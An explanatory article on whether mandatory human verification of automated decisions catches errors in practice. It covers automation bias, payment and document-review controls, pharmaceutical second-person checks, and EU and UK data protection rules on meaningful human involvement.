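# Do mandatory verification steps make human review of automated decisions work?

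## What is a mandatory verification step, and what must happen for it to work?

A mandatory verification step is a point in a workflow where a person must check an automated output before it takes effect. For example, software reads a supplier's invoice and proposes a payment, but the bank sends the money only after an accounts clerk approves it. An insurer's software may mark a claim for denial and send it to a doctor for sign-off. Other names for the practice include "human in the loop", "human oversight" and manual review. Organisations adopt it because software makes mistakes, and often also because a law requires or an auditor expects a person to look before the organisation pays, refuses or scores anyone. People still disagree about when such a check finds mistakes and when it only produces a record that a check took place. Much of the best evidence comes from auditing, hospitals and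 aviation, and a good part of it does not involve AI.

### Decisions, reviewers and records

An automated decision is an output, such as a payment, denial, score or document, that software produces about a particular case and that will have consequences unless someone stops it. Regulators differ on whether this includes the output of software that only applies fixed rules. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, defines a decision as a conclusion reached "after consideration or analysis". This excludes systems that merely apply a rule a human has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes systems that run on fixed rules as well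 as those that run on AI. The wider definition is more useful for verification because a fixed rule that multiplies a misread quantity by the right price produces a wrong payment, just as a learned model would, and a clerk needs the same invoice to find the error.

The reviewer is the person whose approval the workflow requires. The engineer who built the system and the colleague who typed in the data are not reviewers, because they don't look at the particular output.

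The underlying record is the source material against which the reviewer can check the system's output, such as the invoice, the medical file or the signed contract. Reviewers can easily confuse it with the explanation that many systems now print beside their proposals, but that explanation is also output. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), professional review needs evidence the reviewer can inspect as well as a rationale the reviewer can follow, because a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims. A clerk who accepts "amount matches purchase order" as a good reason to pay, without looking at the purchase order, has not checked the claim.

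A verification step is mandatory when every output it covers must pass through it. Under optional review, some outputs may go unchecked. For example, a supervisor might sample fifty payments a month, or watch a screen and step in when something seems odd. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common vocabulary in which a human is "in the loop" to approve each decision, "on the loop" to monitor and intervene on exceptions, or "over the loop" to set objectives and review aggregate performance. Mandatory verification is in-the-loop control, the strongest and slowest of the three. Organisations can limit it to the cases with the most at stake, such as payments above a set value.

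Unlike both of these, an appeal happens after the decision has taken effect, and a human reviews the decision only because the affected person asks. The ICO, in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), calls this "human intervention" and reserves "human involvement" for the part people play while the decision is still open. Appeals also catch some kinds of error more often than others. A family that wrongly loses a benefit may complain if it knows how, but a supplier who receives the same payment twice has an incentive not to report it.

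### Automation bias and the empty approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The idea predates current AI and grew out of research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

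Reviewers who rely on software can make two kinds of mistake. A clerk who approves £4,810 for a £4,180 invoice because the software proposed the higher amount makes an error of commission, which means she acts on wrong advice. If the software is meant to flag duplicate invoices but misses one, and the clerk pays it because she saw no flag, she makes an error of omission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow incorrect advice: they overlook the cues that signal an error, or they regard the system as a better judge than themselves. These explain the behaviour better than laziness does. Experience can also strengthen people's belief in the system's judgment. If the system is right in 99 cases out of 100, a reviewer who agrees without looking is right just as often, so in an ordinary week she sees no reason to doubt it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and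 clinical safety* describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when their shift is ending.

The bias matters so much for verification steps because a workflow typically records the approval but not how the reviewer checked the output. Formal compliance means that the required click, tick or signature is present, whatever the reviewer examined. Genuine verification means that the reviewer compared the output with the underlying record in a way that could have revealed an error. Most payments are correct, and a correct payment is approved either way, so a file of approvals is weak evidence of genuine verification.

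The ICO illustrates the difference with a hiring process in which a manager acts on both candidates. One succeeds after the manager weighs up the score, the profile and the responses, while the other fails when the manager clicks to reject because of a low automated score. The EDPS argues that when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process has in effect become automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. This can happen even when the reviewer is not careless. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner and colleagues, who attribute the "rubber stamp" to people lacking the time, context or skills to decide the individual case.

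Making a check mandatory does not by itself make it work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* lists three ways mandatory verification can go wrong: it can use up scarce time, become a formality, or strengthen a user's attachment to a mistaken initial view.

### Five links

A verification step stops a wrong output only if the reviewer opens the underlying record, compares the relevant item with the output, notices the mismatch and rejects the output, and the rejection then takes effect.

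Opening the record can take effort because the file may sit in another system behind another login, and automation bias makes reviewers less likely to make that effort. *Black Box Warning* quotes a passage from the aviation literature in which Skitka and colleagues argue that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or to process all the information they have. Automation bias therefore threatens both the first and second links.

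The second link, comparing the relevant item, depends on the kind of error. *Integrating ERM Concepts to Help Reduce Improper Payments* (Flavin, 2026), a presentation by an official of the US federal audit office, includes among improper payments those in the wrong amount, those to ineligible recipients, duplicates, payments for goods that never arrived and payments that don't account for a discount. No single document exposes all of these errors. A reviewer can find a wrong amount by checking the invoice, but needs the earlier payments to find a duplicate and the delivery records to find missing goods. A reviewer can therefore read the invoice carefully and still miss an error that shows up only in another record.

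Noticing an error takes attention and knowledge of the work. Swapped digits are easy to miss late in the day, and someone who has never used diagnosis codes won't recognize an implausible one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) makes the general point that expertise is useful because it improves detection, not simply because a human approved the result.

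A reviewer who has noticed a mismatch may still approve the payment. She may lack the authority to refuse it, doubt her own judgment because the system is usually right, or have a daily target that each rejection makes harder to meet. A rejection can also fail to stop the payment if the payment file has already gone to the bank or if the software submits the same payment again the next night.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, based on a general framework for human oversight. The right information must be available, the overseer must detect the relevant cues, interpret them correctly and be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist. The EDPS, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), includes the condition that the overseer have "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. This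 condition affects every link in the chain that depends on the reviewer, since someone who does not want to find errors can fail at any of them.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An organisation's software proposes 10,000 payments, and 100 of them are wrong. The rules tell reviewers to open the record every time, but the software lets them approve without doing so. They open it in 60% of cases. In 80% of those they compare the right item. Where they do so on a wrong payment, they notice the mismatch 80% of the time, and 95% of the mismatches they notice end in a stopped payment. (This last figure covers both the rejection and its taking effect.) The number of wrong payments stopped is the product of the rates:

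100 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 36

Apart from the 60%, none of these rates looks alarming, and yet nearly two thirds of the wrong payments go out.

Management then changes the software so that the approve button stays grey until the reviewer opens the record. If nothing else changes, reviewers open 100% of the records instead of 60% and stop about 61 wrong payments. But they now have 4,000 more records to open in the same working hours. Suppose they cope by spending less time on each one, and the share they compare carefully falls from 80% to 50%. They would then stop 38 wrong payments, two more than before the change, while recorded compliance, the share of payments whose record someone opened, would still rise from 60% to 100%.

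| Of 100 wrong payments | Software does not force opening | Forced opening, nothing else changes | Forced opening, comparison drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer opens the record | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer compares the right item | 48 | 80 | 50 |
| Reviewer notices the mismatch | 38 | 64 | 40 |
| Payment stops | 36 | 61 | 38 |
| Payment goes out | 64 | 39 | 62 |

Before the change, reviewers opened the record and compared the right item in 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of cases. If forced opening reduces careful comparison to 48%, the change brings no gain. Below 48%, the organisation stops fewer wrong payments than it did when reviewers could skip the record. The log will show 100% of records opened whatever the rate of careful comparison.

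The example may overstate the benefit of forcing reviewers to open every record, because it assumes they already open wrong and right payments equally often. In practice, they may pick out the payments that look odd. If they already opened the record for 80 of the 100 wrong payments, they would have stopped about 49 wrong payments before the change, and forcing them to open the rest would stop 12 more, rather than the 24 in the example.

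*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies the same kind of arithmetic to a real programme, simulating errors in American food assistance. It assigns separate probabilities to the software flagging an error and the human correcting it, so that either can vary while the other stays fixed. In that model, a failed correction still takes up review time. The same is true in the invented example, where forced opening makes reviewers open about 164 more records for each additional wrong payment they stop, even if none of them becomes less careful.

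### Missed errors and overcorrection

The calculation so far leaves out the 9,900 correct payments. A reviewer may misread a correct invoice, or compare it with the wrong purchase order, and stop or change a payment that should have gone through. This is overcorrection, which is less familiar than the opposite error of missing a wrong output.

Suppose reviewers wrongly see a mismatch in 2% of the correct payments they compare and, as before, 95% of these mismatches lead to a stop. Reviewers then delay about 90 correct payments before the software change, and about 150 with forced opening if they remain as careful. The change therefore stops 24 more wrong payments but delays 60 more correct ones. Leaving aside reviewers' time, it is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about two and a half times as much as a needless stop.

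The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, is not enough to measure how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to warrant stepping in. A reviewer can catch more errors by judging outputs more accurately, or by demanding less evidence before rejecting them, which also increases needless rejections. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, which uses a model rather than measured data, staff who lose their usual automated checker detect 21.5% of errors if the organisation tolerates false alarms on 5% of correct work, and 50.6% if it tolerates 20%, with the same skill in both cases.

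For this reason, the most demanding standard of oversight that Gaube and colleagues set requires reviewers to intervene when outputs are wrong and trust the system where it works well. Distrust can keep reviewers from meeting that standard just as much as automation bias can. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts that what human factors researchers call the "disuse" of automation often follows false alarms, because people who have seen them stop relying on the system even where it is right.

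Some cases fit neither error because the record does not show which decision is correct. Flavin separately mentions payments that an agency's review cannot classify as proper or improper. A reviewer who can only approve or reject must guess at these cases, and any count of her mistakes will depend on how someone later classifies them.

How much each error matters depends on the output. An overpaid supplier can return the money, and a payment held for a day may require only an apology. But if a reviewer misreads a household's file and delays a correct benefit payment by three weeks, the household may be unable to pay its rent.

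## How are verification steps built into payment and document systems?

Most payment controls still divide the work between people, as they did long before software began proposing payments. Document systems more often disable the approve button until a single reviewer has completed a required step. Both kinds of system keep logs, but some logs are much better evidence than others that somebody compared the output with the underlying record.

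### Dividing a payment between people

Separation of duties means no one person can take a payment from start to finish. One employee sets up the supplier in the system, another orders the goods, a third confirms that they arrived and a fourth approves the invoice. An employee who wants to pay an invented supplier needs a colleague's help, and more than one person has a chance to catch an honest mistake. US federal law imposes a version of this. Under the U.S. Code's *Vouchers* section, disbursing officials, who pay out the money, may do so only on a voucher (a formal request for payment) certified by the head of the agency or by an employee with the head's written authority. The *Auditing and Settling Accounts* subchapter bars disbursing officials from auditing vouchers for which they are responsible.

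Banks and finance departments often divide the work of making a payment between two people. One person enters the amount, account and date, and the instruction waits in a queue until a second person releases it under a different login. The software blocks the first person from releasing it. The protection depends on what the second person sees. If the screen shows only "140 payments, $612,000", that person can't check any payment against its invoice. Adding more people does not solve this by itself. Three people took part when Citibank mistakenly paid Revlon's lenders in 2020.

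When one person enters a payment and another releases it, the first has to read the invoice to type in the details. If software does the typing, the organisation may still describe the control as two-stage, but only the releaser has any occasion to look at the invoice, and she has less reason to do so than the person who typed from it.

Approval limits determine who must approve a payment. A clerk might approve payments up to $5,000, a manager up to $50,000 and a director anything larger. This reserves senior people's time for the payments that could do the most damage, but the director probably knows less than the clerk about what the warehouse ordered, and she may sign because the manager already has. An employee can also avoid the manager's review by splitting a $9,000 purchase into two orders of $4,500, so a well-built system adds up recent orders from the same supplier before it applies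 the limit.

All of these are preventive controls, which act before the money leaves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US federal audit office, tells managers to prioritize preventive controls in the current edition of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. This edition also added requirements on fraud and improper payments, and it took effect with fiscal year 2026.

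### Matching the order, the receipt and the invoice

In a three-way match, software compares the buyer's purchase order, the warehouse's receipt and the supplier's invoice line by line, checking quantities and prices. If they agree, it schedules the payment. Otherwise, it puts the invoice in an exception queue, where a clerk decides what to do.

Suppose a buyer orders 100 units at $50 each. The warehouse counts 90 units on arrival, and the supplier bills for 100.

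Amount claimed: 100 × $50 = $5,000

Amount supported: 90 × $50 = $4,500

Difference: $500

The error shows up only in the warehouse's count. The order and the invoice match, so a system that compared only those two would pay $5,000.

Most organisations set a tolerance, a difference small enough to ignore, because otherwise rounding and minor freight charges would fill the exception queue. A tolerance of 2% on a $5,000 invoice is $100. The $500 difference is five times that, so the software holds the invoice. If the warehouse had counted 98 units, the supported amount would have been $4,900, and the software would have paid the full $5,000 without anyone looking at it. An organisation that received 1,000 such invoices a year would pay $100,000 for goods that never came, and none of those invoices would appear in its exception queue.

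Whether an invoice gets reviewed also depends on how the software calculates the tolerance. If it divides the $100 by the supported $4,900 instead of the invoiced $5,000, the difference is 2.04% and the invoice goes to the queue after all. If it applies 2% separately to quantity and price, a supplier who delivered 100 units at an agreed $50 can bill for 102 units at $51 without triggering a review. Each difference is exactly 2%, but the $5,202 total is just over 4% too high. A dollar cap on each invoice, together with a running total for each supplier, limits both problems.

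The clerk who finds the $5,000 invoice in her queue can reasonably pay $4,500, hold the whole invoice, or ask the supplier for a $500 credit. She needs to check with the warehouse before refusing anything, because the missing ten units may have arrived on a later lorry, which would make the invoice right and the receipt out of date. If she is in a hurry and the software allows it, she can instead change the receipt from 90 to 100. The match then succeeds, and the payment looks like any other clean match unless somebody examines the receipt's history. Organisations therefore try not to let the people who clear exceptions edit receipts.

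A match can also catch a duplicate invoice if the software tracks how many units the warehouse has received and how many the organisation has already paid for. If the supplier bills again for the same 90 units, the software finds no unpaid units on the receipt and sends the invoice to the queue. Software that compares each invoice with the order without checking earlier payments would approve the duplicate for payment.

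Three-way matching depends on the warehouse count. A worker who sees "100 expected" on his screen can type 100 without opening the boxes, and any error by the supplier will then pass the match. Some warehouses hide the expected quantity so that the worker has to count. This makes the count an independent check, meaning one made without knowing the expected answer, rather than a primed check, which is made with that knowledge. The distinction matters because most invoices never reach the exception queue, and for those the warehouse count may be the last time a person checks anything.

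Matching an order, receipt and invoice does not show who owns the bank account. A fraudster can write to the accounts department in a real supplier's name, ask it to use a new account, and divert a payment even when the goods arrived and the price was right. The usual defence is a call-back. An employee puts the change on hold, finds a telephone number in the contract or existing supplier file, and asks a known contact there to confirm the new details. The employee should not use a number from the request, since a fraudster would have supplied that too. Asking the contact to read out the new account number is safer than reading it to them, because a busy contact may say "yes" to a routine-sounding question without checking. After the call, a second employee activates the change.

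### Officials who answer for payments that computers prepare

The US government adds personal liability to separation of duties. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* section, the official who certifies a voucher is responsible for the information in it and in the supporting records, for the computation and for the legality of the payment. That official must repay any payment that was wrong because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading, that a law prohibited, or that was not a legal obligation of the fund that paid it. The disbursing official has the narrower task of checking, where necessary, the voucher's form, its approvals and whether the sums are correct "on the facts certified", so responsibility for the facts themselves stays with the certifying official.

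Computers now prepare many of these payments, and a certifying officer may never open the records behind most of them. GAO stated in a 2003 report on defence payments that automation does not change the officer's accountability and legal liability for a payment. She therefore has a strong reason to want errors found but no extra time to look for them, so in practice she has to rely on the controls inside the payment system and on the people who run it.

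The U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* section lets the head of an agency have staff examine a random statistical sample of vouchers before payment, instead of every voucher, where this saves money. According to GAO's *DOD Voucher Prepayment Examination*, the ceiling for sampling in 2003 was $2,500 per voucher, and each agency had to set its own limit up to that amount by weighing the costs and benefits of examination. GAO could approve exceptions to the ceiling case by case. An officer who relied in good faith on an authorised sample was not liable for a loss on a voucher outside it, provided that the agency diligently tried to recover the money.

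A ceiling matters because sampling misses most individual errors. Suppose an agency has 10,000 vouchers, of which 1% are wrong, and its staff examine 500 at random. Even if they spot every error in the sample, they can expect to find only about five of the 100 wrong vouchers, and the agency pays the other 95. The sample does give the agency a rough estimate of its error rate, which it can use to decide whether to examine more. The 95 missed vouchers could cost at most $237,500 with a ceiling of $2,500 per voucher, but up to $47.5 million with a ceiling of $500,000.

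The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the American military's bills, asked to examine only a sample of certain vouchers for contract payments up to $500,000. GAO refused in *Statistical Sampling Plan for Voucher Prepayment Examination*, finding that the request did not justify its projected savings of about $4.2 million a year or explain how the plan would protect the government's interest. It also warned that certifying officers would risk personal liability for improper payments if the agency used sampling without GAO's approval.

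The statute allows the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to release officers from liability. But the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Certifying Officer Training* explains that the Justice Department concluded in 1991 that this power violated the separation of powers. Officers who face a claim now petition for relief under their own agency's procedures.

### Screens that make the reviewer do something

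Document systems usually have one reviewer, so they can't rely on one person's work to expose another's mistakes. Designers instead make the reviewer complete a step before approving. Suppose software reads a 40-page lease and fills in five fields, including a monthly rent of $12,400. That figure appears in the rent clause on page 3, but an amendment on page 37 raises the rent to $14,200.

The simplest design is forced opening, which disables the approve button until the reviewer opens the document, such as a lease. She can still close it and approve within two seconds. A minimum viewing time prevents this. It is a form of friction, meaning time or effort deliberately added before a decision. For someone reviewing 60 leases a day, a 60-second timer adds up to an hour of waiting. The timer doesn't affect a careful reviewer who needs eight minutes per lease, but a hurried one can read her email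 until the button is enabled, and her log will still look acceptable. Researchers have measured whether friction improves decisions, but a timer's log can't show whether it improved the decision on a particular lease.

Field-by-field confirmation ties the review more closely to the content. The screen shows each extracted value beside its source passage, and the reviewer confirms the values one at a time. This reduces searching and makes it easy to catch a misread value, such as $12,400 beside a clause that reads $14,200. The method works badly when the software has chosen the wrong passage. In the example, the reviewer sees $12,400 next to a clause that does say $12,400, and confirms it. To catch the error, she would have to search for the amendment, which is the kind of work the screen is meant to save her. She can also miss fields the software left out, because they have no passage on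 the screen to check.

Blind re-entry hides the software's answer from the reviewer, who finds the rent in the lease and types it into an empty box. The software then compares her value with its own. The field passes if the two match; otherwise, she or a colleague returns to the lease to find out which is right. This is a limited form of re-performance, which means doing the work again from the underlying record and comparing the results. The log then contains a number she could hardly have produced without reading the lease, as long as the software's answer isn't visible on another screen.

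That reasoning holds only for values that are hard to guess. If the field is "renewable, yes or no" and nine leases in ten are renewable, a reviewer who always types "yes" will agree with accurate software 90% of the time. The reviewer and the software can also make the same mistake. A reviewer who stops at page 3 will type $12,400, and the software will report a match. Re-entry also creates false alarms. If a reviewer mistypes 1% of the values she enters and re-enters all five fields, she will disagree with about 4.9% of the documents that the software read correctly (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 485 in every 9,900. Each disagreement needs a second look, and it becomes an overcorrection if her typed value automatically replaces the software's. Organisations therefore have good reason to restrict re-entry to the few values that matter most. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors it catches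 in practice.

Some systems require a written reason for a decision. If only rejections need one, reviewers can approve with a click but must write a paragraph to disagree, which pushes them towards approval. The US Code of Federal Regulations has a similar rule for drug laboratories, which must record and justify any deviation from their written specifications and test procedures. That is sensible where a quality department has already reviewed and approved the specifications. A software proposal has had no such review, so the same reasoning does not justify requiring reasons only for rejections.

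Requiring reasons for approvals too removes the imbalance, but the reviewer can paste "checked against lease, no issues" sixty times a day, or have an AI assistant write a different version each time. A narrower question, such as "Which is the latest amendment, and what does it change?", is harder to answer without reading the lease, and would have led the reviewer to page 37.

An attestation is a fixed statement such as "I have compared this summary with the lease", which the reviewer accepts before approving. She learns from it what the organisation expects, and will find it harder to claim later that she didn't know. It is little better evidence than a click alone that she compared the documents, because the wording is the same whether or not she did.

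An electronic signature tied to one version of a document records which draft the reviewer approved. The software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and binds it to the signer's identity and the time. If someone edits the summary after approval, the signature no longer matches. This is particularly useful for documents that software drafts, because a user may regenerate the text several times. The fingerprint should cover the lease as well as the summary. Otherwise nobody can be sure afterwards which version of the lease the reviewer had.

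### Second-person checks in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturing has some of the most detailed verification rules, and they have covered automated equipment for decades. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Charge-in of components* section, a second person must examine each container of ingredients that goes to production, checking that the quality department released the ingredient, that the weight matches the batch record and that the label is right. One person then adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies the addition. The Code's *Calculation of yield* (2013) section requires one person to calculate how much product came out, compared with how much should have, and a second person to verify the figure independently.

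The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* section allows automated equipment to take the first person's place if one person checks that the equipment did the job properly. Manufacturers must also check the inputs and outputs of their computer systems for accuracy. How thoroughly and how often they check depends on each system's complexity and reliability. This is a reasonable way to ration effort, but it reduces checking where automation complacency is already most likely.

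The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces these rules, does not require a person to repeat all of the machine's calculations by hand. After manufacturers commented on the proposed wording, the agency changed it in *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) to make this clear. The rules require someone to establish that the equipment worked, but let the manufacturer decide how.

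The Code of Federal Regulations' *Batch production and control records* section requires each batch record to identify the people who performed and checked every significant step, or the person who checked it if a machine performed it. A name is evidence that the person was present. The weights, laboratory results and yield, which the manufacturer must also record, are more informative because these figures can be inconsistent with one another. Under the *Production record review* section, the quality department reviews the whole record before the batch leaves, and a yield outside the permitted range counts as a discrepancy. If a batch should have produced 200,000 tablets but produced 184,000, the yield is 92%, and a manufacturer with a 95% minimum has to account for the shortfall even if every step was initialled. Much like a three-way match, the yield calculation exposes an error that no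 single entry would reveal.

In April 2026 the FDA applied these rules to documents that AI had written. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small manufacturer in Michigan, had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's warning letter to the owner, treated her failure to review those documents for accuracy and compliance as a violation. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality department must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

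The case also shows that a review's effectiveness depends on which record the reviewer checks against. Inspectors found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which the law requires. The owner replied that she hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent never told her about it. A reviewer could have found that omission only by comparing the AI's documents with the regulations, and the letter does not specify how to do this. The company had problems beyond its use of AI, including insects in the facility and batch records that nobody reviewed before release, so the case is weak evidence of how a competent quality department would handle AI drafts.

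The European Union is writing rules for AI in drug manufacturing. *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft published by PIC/S, an international body of drug inspectorates, would allow AI in critical applications only if the model stays fixed during use and always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI, including large language models, should not be used in those applications. In other manufacturing applications, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure its outputs are suitable.

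Under the draft, manufacturers who test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision would have to define that person's responsibility, keep records of the process, and monitor the person's training and "consistent performance" as they would for any other manual task. Depending on the risk and on how well they had tested the model, they might need to review or test every output. This goes further than requiring a signature, because manufacturers would have to measure how reliably the reviewer works. A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer that wants to replace human inspectors first has to find out how many defects the inspectors catch. The draft does not set a minimum detection rate for reviewers.

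The draft's final form is uncertain. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments and was being revised. Some of the responses favoured allowing generative AI, and at its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts whether technical safeguards could make that acceptable. The questions included what human oversight would still be necessary with those safeguards, and whether any critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards and oversight. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that EMA aims, under its work plan, to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

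### What each design can prove

The table ranks the designs roughly from weakest to strongest by the evidence of review they leave. Presence means the log shows that an authorised person approved at a certain time. Access means the log also shows that her account opened the underlying record. A work product is something she produced, such as a counted quantity or a typed value, that would have been difficult to produce without examining the record or the goods. The ranking does not measure how well reviewers find errors. A conscientious reviewer with only an approve button may well find more errors than a careless one who retypes every field.

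| Design | What the system can prove afterwards | How a hurried reviewer could satisfy it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Presence: she accepted a fixed statement | Tick the box |
| Separation of duties, with entry and release by different people | Presence: two accounts acted | Release the whole batch on its total, or borrow a colleague's login |
| Approval limit | Presence: someone senior enough approved | Sign because a junior colleague already has |
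| Certification by a liable official | Presence: a named person accepted responsibility | Certify whatever the payment system has passed |
| Electronic signature tied to one version | Presence, and exactly which text she approved | Sign it unread |
| Record must open before approval | Access | Open the file and close it again |
| Minimum viewing time | Access, and how long the window stayed open | Do something else until the timer ends |
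| Field-by-field confirmation beside the source | Access to the passages the software chose, with a click for each | Click down the list |
| Written reason | Presence if any text will do; a work product if the answer needs a fact missing from the output | Paste a stock sentence |
| Second-person verification of drug records | Presence if she only initials; a work product if she records her own reading or calculation | Initial the box after the first person, or copy the first person's figure |
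| Call-back on changed bank details | Presence if she only ticks "called"; a work product if she records the account number the payee read out | Ring the number in the request, or tick without ringing |
| Three-way match | A work product, if the warehouse counted without seeing the expected quantity | Copy the quantity from the delivery note, or edit the receipt to clear the exception |
| Blind re-entry of key values | A work product: a value she typed without seeing the software's answer | Copy it from another screen, or guess a common value |

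## What does the law accept as real human review?

Data protection law gives people extra protection when software alone makes a decision that matters to them. Most of that protection no longer applies if a human took a real part in the decision. Organisations can therefore avoid legal duties, and sometimes fines, by showing that a person reviewed the output. Lawmakers have therefore had to say how much that person must do, and their requirements range from reading a patient's medical history to signing a form.

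### What depends on the answer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A law firm's commentary, Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), lists only three grounds for an exception: contract, legal obligation and consent. Even then, the organisation must safeguard the person's rights, and under two of the three exceptions it must let the person contest the decision with a human.

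In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber over automated decisions about drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts when they suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company calls the fine disproportionate and says that it ended the practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human reviews. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case shows that a company can be fined for having no human reviewer, but not how much a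 reviewer would have had to do to comply with the law.

The EU's Court of Justice came closer to answering that question in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA calculated the score and a bank decided on the loan, so arguably only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This remains true when a bank employee gives the final approval or refusal, if the score has in practice determined the outcome.

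Whether a human really reviewed a decision also matters in British law, but less now depends on it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Organisations may now let software decide alone on wider grounds, including their own legitimate interests, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention when they ask.

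This should make employers less tempted to claim a review that barely happens, since they can admit that software decides and apply the safeguards. But the safeguards cost money, because somebody has to explain decisions and answer challenges, and an employer who believes its managers already review everything will not budget for that work.

### The British test

Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as "based solely on automated processing" when "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Police and other law enforcement bodies follow a parallel rule with the same definition in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act.

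The test depends mostly on the word "meaningful", which the Act does not define. For the ICO, the critical question is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If the person applies the system's outcome without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate, the decision is solely automated. People who helped design or configure the system don't count, because they did that work before anyone applied for the job or loan.

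Authority, discretion and competence are facts about the reviewer and her post, so an employer can document them in advance with a job description and a training record. It is much harder to document whether she considered a particular case. An organisation could easily satisfy the first half of the test on paper and still regularly fail the second, because a manager with all three qualities may never open the file.

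The draft guidance of March 2026 is more detailed. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the draft places more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity. She must have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and she must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. If a supervisor checks a sample of fifty rejections each month after the letters have gone out, the rules on automated decisions therefore still apply to all fifty, however carefully she reads them.

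In October 2026 the regulator extended this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that organisations must assess the whole workflow, and that human involvement at only one stage may not count as meaningful. Suppose one agent chooses which documents to collect about a loan applicant, another summarises them and a third recommends refusal. An officer who reads only the summary, however carefully, cannot tell that the first agent left out a payslip. The regulator recommends that the reviewer weigh the factors the system relied on.

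The ICO's *Human review*, an older set of expectations for auditors, is more practical about working conditions. It says reviewers should have a manageable caseload, enough time and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Organisations should log each override and the reasons for it. They should also log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, which matters more because this second log includes approvals. The document also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

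None of the new guidance appears to be final yet. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a law firm expected the final text that summer (Mondaq, *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*), but the ICO's list of work in progress later gave winter 2026. The ICO, which was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September (ICO, 2026), still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), dated 13 November. The old version remains available as a PDF until the new one is final.

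A statutory code of practice will follow, though according to Mondaq it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

### What the regulator found in recruitment

The best evidence of how organisations apply the test comes from British employers. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the regulator gathered evidence from about 30 of them on how they used automated tools to filter and score job applicants. Its key finding was that many employers who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*.

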